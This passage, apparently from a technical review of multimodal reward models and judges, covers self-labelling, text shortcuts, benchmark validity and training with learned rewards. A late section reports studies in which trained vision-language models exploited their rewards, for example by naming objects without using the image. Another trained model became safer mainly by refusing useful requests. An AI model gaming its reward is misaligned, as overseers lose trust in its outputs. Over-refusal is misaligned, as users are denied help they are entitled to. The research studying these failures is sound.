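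*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that voting rewards concentrate a model on its initial majority answer. This is useful when that answer is right, but otherwise training makes the model more confident in its mistake. For example, if 60% of a model's answers give the same wrong count and each round of training doubles the odds of that answer, its share rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%, so the votes look more convincing each round.

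In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), models trained on their own majority votes improved for a while and then deteriorated rapidly. The voted labels had been getting less accurate before the drop. Removing the wrong labels stabilised training, which is good evidence that they caused the collapse, but identifying them required knowing the true answers.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that collapse becomes more likely with larger training sets and less confident starting models, because learning from one problem also changes the answers to others. In its simulations, models that began with high confidence never collapsed, though they could still settle on wrong answers. None of these three papers is specifically about preference judges.

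*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies self-labelling to a judge based on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. For short-answer questions, the method treats the model's majority answer among 16 samples as preferred over a randomly chosen different answer. For longer answers, the model rewrites one of its own responses to include errors, and the original is treated as preferred. The judge then compares each pair in both orders, and the researchers keep its rationales only if it picks the preferred response both times. They train the judge on those rationales with supervised learning, then repeat the process.

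| Round | General prompts | Hallucination | Reasoning | VL-RewardBench, macro | Multimodal RewardBench, mean of five columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.7% | 30.4% | 54.9% | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| 1 | 39.8% | 36.2% | 59.6% | 45.2% | 51.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 52.9% | 58.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| 3 | 42.5% | 42.6% | 61.2% | 48.8% | 53.8% |
| 4 | 50.3% | 51.4% | 59.6% | 53.8% | 53.9% |

The judge gained 15.5 points on VL-RewardBench, rising from well below the 50% expected from guessing to just above it. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds. The hallucination score then fell by ten points and recovered, although the paper describes its progress as monotonic. Lin and colleagues report diminishing returns after round four. The scores appear to plateau, but such uneven results from one small model are weak evidence about where self-labelling stops working in general.

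Safety rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%, because the method never generated unsafe answers to learn from. A judge could also reject some of the rewritten answers without looking at the picture. In one published example, glass towers that "reflect the afternoon sunlight" become brick buildings that "absorb the evening moonlight".

Voted labels led to better results than the datasets' correct answers on the two categories with mostly short answers, partly because the judge agreed with more of the voted pairs and so kept more of them for training. But the judge can also agree with a wrong label. If the model miscounts the horses both when it answers and when it judges, the filter keeps the wrong label and would have discarded a correct one.

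Other developers filter labels by confidence. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) argues that a model won't improve by training on all of its own labels, so it should keep only the confident ones. Wang and colleagues also used a confidence threshold when GRAM-R² labelled its own text pairs. *West-of-N* (2024), an earlier method for text, warns that an imperfect model will often mislabel pairs and recommends keeping the confident labels. A confidence filter removes uncertain guesses but still lets through confident mistakes. For example, a judge that favours long answers will be most confident when one answer is much longer, so the filter will keep those pairs. MSRL's voted rationales have a similar weakness.

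In the most encouraging case of self-labelling, Yu and colleagues had a 12-billion-parameter model check its own descriptions claim by claim. After four rounds, the share of descriptions that mentioned absent objects fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. In a human evaluation of all kinds of hallucination, the rate fell from 52.7% to 35.6%. The model could correct its own errors because answering "Is the fence red?" is easier than writing a long description without mistakes. Lin and colleagues' judge lacked this advantage because it had to compare whole answers.

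### Cost, coverage and inherited bias

| Source of the label | Main cost | What it can label | Errors it is likely to pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | At least one model call per answer or pair; labelling took eight times as long as training for RLAIF-V's smaller model | Almost any answer, including its tone and safety | The teacher's tastes and blind spots, such as a preference for long explanations |
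| A stored answer | Many sampled solutions per question | Questions with one correct answer | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| An edited caption | Seconds on an ordinary processor | Colours, numbers, sizes and positions | Sensitivity to artificial errors but not natural ones |
| A program that checks a model's own outputs | Many sampled outputs, plus existing answers, object labels or a detector | Whatever the program can detect | Anything the program overlooks |
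| The model's own vote or confidence | Repeated sampling, and often several rounds of training | Any image, though votes need short answers | The model's own confident mistakes |

When two generated pictures both match the prompt and one is simply more attractive, a preference label made without human annotators can come only from another model or from the judge itself. Either label is a guess about human taste that only people can check. Edited captions and claim-by-claim checks label factual mistakes so cheaply that developers have little reason to pay for large numbers of human labels for them. A few hundred careful human judgements are still worth buying, but they would probably be more useful for checking the automatic labels than as extra training data.

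## What a higher benchmark score shows

Most tests of multimodal judges measure how often the judge's verdict matches a stored label. A judge can score well without using the image if the wording of the answers gives the label away. Even a judge that uses the image carefully may work poorly for choosing answers or training another model, because the answers it scores there will be unlike those in the test.

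### Correct verdicts without the image

A text shortcut is a cue in the wording that predicts the label in one dataset but fails in others. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for such cues by training scalar reward models with and without images on three existing datasets, VLFeedback, RLHF-V and POVID. They started each model from InternVL2-8B and tested it on unseen pairs from the dataset it was trained on.

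| Images in training | Images in the test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Removing the images from both training and testing lowered scores by only 1.2 points on average. Removing them only at test time lowered the scores of models trained with images by just 2.8 points, so these models had learned to rely mostly on the text.

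Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers tested each model on the other two datasets. The models trained with images averaged 91.4% on their own datasets and 68.1% on the unfamiliar ones. The POVID model scored 100% on its own test but 47.8% on one of the others, slightly worse than guessing.

Length is one of the cues. The preferred answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V's pairs but only 31.5% of POVID's, so a model that learned from RLHF-V to favour longer answers would usually be wrong on POVID. But the text-only models stayed accurate after the researchers balanced the lengths, so the models must have used subtler cues too. In POVID, the errors inserted into the losing answers are often descriptive details irrelevant to the question. A model can learn to penalise such details whether or not they are true.

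The researchers also split each unfamiliar test set by whether the text-only model judged the pair correctly. The model trained with images was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong than on those it got right. They conclude that shortcuts severely limit how well these models generalise. The gap probably overstates the effect of shortcuts, because some pairs are hard or mislabelled, and two models trained on the same data would share many mistakes even if both used the images. Splitting the pairs by the errors of a second image-trained model would show how much of the gap these other factors explain.

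These shortcuts could also affect VL-RewardBench, whose hallucination pairs come from POVID, RLHF-V and RLAIF-V. Li and colleagues, who built the benchmark, report that its preferred and rejected answers have similar lengths, but similar length doesn't remove subtler cues. R1-Reward was trained on POVID and RLAIF-V, so its 85.7% score on hallucination may include pairs it could have judged without seeing the photograph.

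### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

To reduce this reliance on text, Li, Wen and colleagues train two copies of the reward model side by side, one with images and one without. They multiply the first copy's loss on each pair by a weight:

weight = L(text) / (L(text) + L(image))

Here L(text) and L(image) are the two copies' Bradley-Terry losses on that pair. Suppose the copy with images gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.7, for a loss of 0.36. If the text-only copy gives it 0.9, its loss is 0.11 and the weight is 0.23. If the text-only copy gives it 0.2, its loss is 1.61 and the weight is 0.82. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs where the wording is a poor guide to which answer is preferred. The developers discard the text-only copy after training, so the finished model needs no extra compute to run.

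Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the models' own datasets fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The gain matters more than the loss for a reward model that will score new kinds of answers. Smaller reward models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data.

The researchers also had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question and let each reward model choose one. GPT-4o graded the chosen answers on three tests, and higher scores are better on all three.

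| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Reweighting improved all nine results, some only slightly. The ordinary POVID model had a perfect score on its own test, but using it for selection on LLaVA-Bench gave a score 3.7 points lower than using no selection.

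These are all scalar models. A judge that writes a rationale might rely less on shortcuts because it has to describe the image, but the accuracy reward does not check that description. Developers could adapt the method to GRPO by favouring pairs that a text-only judge gets wrong. Selecting only those pairs would also select many wrong labels, as R1-Reward's filter probably did. The weighting formula is safer because a wrong label that gives both copies equally high loss gets a weight of only 0.5.

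### Better standards or better guessing

Training on text could raise a judge's score on image tasks by teaching it sound standards, such as preferring correct arithmetic. It could also teach the judge cues that happen to match the labels, or make it better at comparing an answer with a picture. MSRL's 18-point gain on general prompts could come from any mixture of these.

A reward model that scores higher after training on text may have become better at using the images or only at judging the wording. Testing it with the images hidden, before and after the training, would help to separate these explanations. Suppose its score rises from 60% to 70% with the images. If it also rises from 55% to 65% without them, the gain came from the wording. If it stays at 55% without them, the gain depends on the images.

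A gain from the wording may still be legitimate, since a rude answer is worse whatever the photograph shows. Developers can check whether the judge has learned sound standards or shortcuts by repeating the test on pairs from a source it has never trained on, where sound standards should still help but shortcuts usually won't.

Swapping the image is a stricter test of whether the judge uses it. For example, a judge could compare the answers "a yellow raincoat" and "a red raincoat" twice, once with a photograph of a kayaker in yellow and once with a photograph of a kayaker in red. The text is identical both times, but the correct verdict reverses. A judge that ignores the photographs and always gives the same verdict gets one of the two right, however much it has learned about wording. If a pair counts only when both verdicts are right, that judge scores zero, while one that guesses at random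 each time scores 25%. Swapping also avoids blank images, which can confuse a judge that was not trained on them.

### Predicting votes and understanding pictures

Judges of generated images can have the opposite problem, where they look at the picture but neglect the prompt. HPSv3 predicts people's votes better than the vision-language model it started from, but is worse at telling a true description of an image from a false one. Su and colleagues tested several ways to train on votes without losing this ability, using a model with 2 billion parameters:

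- **Changing fewer weights.** Training only small added matrices, or only the last four layers, preserved slightly more visual understanding but made the model worse at predicting votes.
- **Merging.** Averaging the trained model's weights with the original's did not improve vote prediction, and visual understanding was worse than a simple average of the two models' scores would suggest.
- **Keeping the output layer.** The researchers asked the model whether an image was a good picture of the prompt and trained the probability of "Yes". This largely preserved visual understanding but cost about two points in predicting votes.

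Generative judges also keep their output layer, so they may forget less than scalar models. The experiment is only indirect evidence, because it used no written reasoning or reinforcement learning.

Changing the data worked better. An ordinary pair has one prompt and two images, which often differ in beauty as well as accuracy. Su and colleagues added pairs with one image and two descriptions, only one of which is true. The score can be split into two parts:

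r(image, prompt) = b(image) + m(image, prompt)

Here b is the image's general appeal, whatever the prompt, and m is how well it matches this particular prompt. When both descriptions accompany the same image, b cancels out:

r(image, true) − r(image, false) = m(image, true) − m(image, false)

The model can then reduce its loss only by getting better at matching images to descriptions. The researchers made about 37,000 such pairs from existing visual datasets by swapping colours, reversing positions or changing a count by one. They mixed these with about 120,000 ordinary pairs.

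The resulting model agreed with 66.3% of votes on the ImageReward test set, almost the same as HPSv3's 66.8%, and did much better on the visual tests. The usual trade-off therefore seems to come from the training data rather than from a basic conflict between the two skills. The visual tests use the same format as the added pairs, which makes the new model look somewhat better than it is.

Choosing between generated images is a fairer test. Su and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 50 images per prompt on GenEval, which checks objects, counts, colours and positions. The images their model chose scored 64.5% with one image generator and 78.1% with another, compared with 62.4% and 75.7% for the next-best reward models. Training generators with their model as the reward also gave better GenEval results. One generator trained with HPSv3 as the reward produced a photorealistic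 portrait on a black background when prompted for a flat vector logo on a white one.

### Whether the score predicts better choices

The main evidence that VL-RewardBench measures something useful is that a judge's accuracy on it correlates with how much the judge's choices improve a model's answers. Li and colleagues had six generative judges choose among eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions about images. The correlation was 0.946 when Qwen2-VL-7B wrote the answers and 0.914 when LLaVA-OneVision-7B did.

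These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. With only six judges, the 95% confidence interval for the lower correlation runs from about 0.40 to 0.99. Some of the benchmark's reasoning pairs also come from MMMU-Pro. A model that can solve college-level questions will tend to do well at both tasks, so the correlation may mostly reflect general ability. The correlation supports choosing a strong model over a weak one, but it is little help in comparing two judges that share a starting model and differ by a few points, which is the comparison developers usually need.

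Results from text-only models are less encouraging. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists nine reward models from a group it classes as strong, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5. Language models trained with them using PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The two sets of scores have a correlation of −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models. The correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-N results is 0.71, but it falls to 0.35 without the weakest reward model. It seems that a reward model has to be good enough to train with, but that higher benchmark scores beyond that made no visible difference. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, benchmark accuracy also did not predict how much a reward model improved the choice among sampled answers.

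### Using judges to train other models

In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues trained a small vision-language model (3 billion parameters) with different rewards and measured much more than its mathematical ability. They used GRPO, in one pass over prompts about perception, charts and reasoning. The table compares the exact-match rule, R1-Reward and their own scalar model, also called BaseReward.

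| Test | Before training | Rule | R1-Reward | BaseReward | Rule and BaseReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 43.1 | 46.3 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 47.5 |
| MMBench | 77.7 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| MME-RealWorld, perception | 45.2 | 45.7 | 45.5 | 46.4 | 48.3 |
| MME-RealWorld, reasoning | 36.9 | 36.4 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 39.4 |
| MMStar | 54.7 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| V* | 74.9 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
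| LLaVA-Bench | 82.3 | 80.3 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| WildVision | 48.4 | 46.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| MathVista | 61.8 | 63.1 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 64.3 |

The rule improved the mathematics and hallucination results but lowered both conversation scores, LLaVA-Bench and WildVision, by two points. The reward models improved conversation but left mathematics slightly worse than before training. Combining the rule with BaseReward gave the best or joint-best result on eight of the nine measures.

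The combined reward is 1 for an exact match and σ(BaseReward's score) for any other answer. This design is slightly fragile because Bradley-Terry training fixes only the gaps between scores. Adding 3 to every score would leave BaseReward's rankings unchanged, but the reward for a wrong answer that had scored 0 would rise from 0.50 to 0.95, close to the reward for a correct one. Zhang and colleagues also left out a penalty that would have kept scores near zero, because it lowered benchmark accuracy. The combined reward still worked well in their experiment, but it might not with another reward model.

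The benchmarks rank the two judges in opposite orders. BaseReward leads R1-Reward by 9.4 points on VL-RewardBench's macro accuracy and trails it by 9.4 on Multimodal RewardBench. Training with BaseReward produced scores that were 0.8 points higher on average. Zhang and colleagues report only one result for each reward, so that lead could be partly due to chance.

*Learning What Matters* compares seven reward models using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each reward model chose the pairs for training LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The table shows three of the seven reward models.

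| Reward model | VL-RewardBench, macro | LLaVA-Bench | WildVision | LLaVA-Bench Wilder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 90.3 | 54.9 | 67.8 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 44.0% | 100.3 | 67.3 | 71.6 |
| MM-RLHF judge | 51.0% | 101.4 | 67.1 | 76.2 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 71.8% | 101.8 | 68.3 | 77.5 |

UnifiedReward-Think scores almost 21 points higher than the MM-RLHF judge on VL-RewardBench, but the model trained with it scores only 0.4 to 1.3 points higher. One likely reason is that VL-RewardBench consists of unusually hard pairs, while ordinary answers may be much easier to rank. Another is that some of DPO's benefit may not depend on correct labels, since random labels worked as well as checked ones in the earlier captioning experiment. A run with random labels would show whether that explains the similar results here.

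R1-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think have therefore had at least one test of this kind. The published evidence for MSRL, VR-Thinker and MT-RL-Judge is how often their verdicts match labels. It is still unknown whether MSRL's nine-point gain on VL-RewardBench would help train a better model. *You Only Judge Once* reports that GRPO with its scalar reward model substantially improved open-ended answers without harming short-answer accuracy.

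### When training exploits the reward

A judge's mistakes matter more during training than in a benchmark, because the model being trained can learn to exploit them. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with requests about images, where the model should answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. They trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes using three automatic rewards. The first scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. The second also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The third added a keyword check for visual evidence and a penalty for hallucination.

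A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged whether each response had exploited its reward. These are the percentages that it classed as reward hacking on the clearer requests:

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| With answer keywords | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| With answer keywords and visual evidence | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

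Larger models exploited the rewards less, but with the form-only reward, 54.9% of the largest model's responses were still worse than before reinforcement learning. Answer keywords reduced this share to 26.4%. Ambiguous requests made reward hacking more common, raising the smallest model's rate to 48.1% with the form-only reward.

The visual evidence check increased hacking at every size, apparently because a model could satisfy it by naming objects without using the image properly. Yao and colleagues contrast this with an experiment on charts, where a vision-language model checked the evidence and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that the results differed because the second checker was more reliable. That is plausible, but they changed the task as well as the checker. The same vision-language model also served as the checker during training and the judge afterwards, so the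 trained model may have learned to satisfy that particular judge.

The paper also claims that reinforcement learning creates new failures. It measures the hacking rate among responses that earned more reward than the earlier model's response to the same request. In several settings this rate was higher than the overall hacking rate, so gains in reward often went to bad responses. But the measure does not exclude cases where the earlier response was also hacking. The large share of responses that got worse is better evidence for the claim.

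These rewards were rules. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (Zou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about learned rewards, using 39,369 preference pairs about helpfulness and safety. One of its tests, SIUO, contains requests that become risky only when the image and text are combined. The table shows the percentage of answers that were safe, useful, or both, for models with 4 billion parameters.

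| Training | Safe | Useful | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 92.2 | 40.7 |
| PPO | 50.3 | 88.0 | 43.1 |
| GRPO | 70.7 | 24.0 | 9.6 |
| PrefMind | 50.3 | 89.2 | 43.7 |

The model trained with GRPO became safer mainly by giving far fewer useful answers, which suggests that it refused too often. Its average score across eight tests barely reflects this problem, since it fell by only 0.4 points.

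PrefMind, Zou and colleagues' own method, trains two copies of a vision-language model, a generator and a critic, to judge preference pairs and discuss their verdicts. When both reach the correct verdict, the generator writes an improved answer, and its reward depends on whether the critic rates that answer above the better one in the original pair. With 4 billion parameters, PrefMind had lower preference accuracy than PPO and GRPO but produced better answers on average. Its average across the eight tests was 1.3 points higher than PPO's, although almost two thirds of that lead came from LLaVA-Bench. With 2 billion parameters, GRPO and DPO both had higher averages than PrefMind.

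Comparisons between versions of PrefMind are more informative because the versions compared differ in only one part of the method. A single model acting as both generator and critic judged preferences about as accurately as the separate generator (72.5% against 72.7%) and slightly less accurately than the separate critic (74.8% against 76.9%). But its answers improved by only 0.4 points over the untrained model's, compared with 2.4 points for the two-model version. Giving more weight to judging during training raised preference accuracy by 1.3 to 1.5 points and produced a smaller improvement in the answers.
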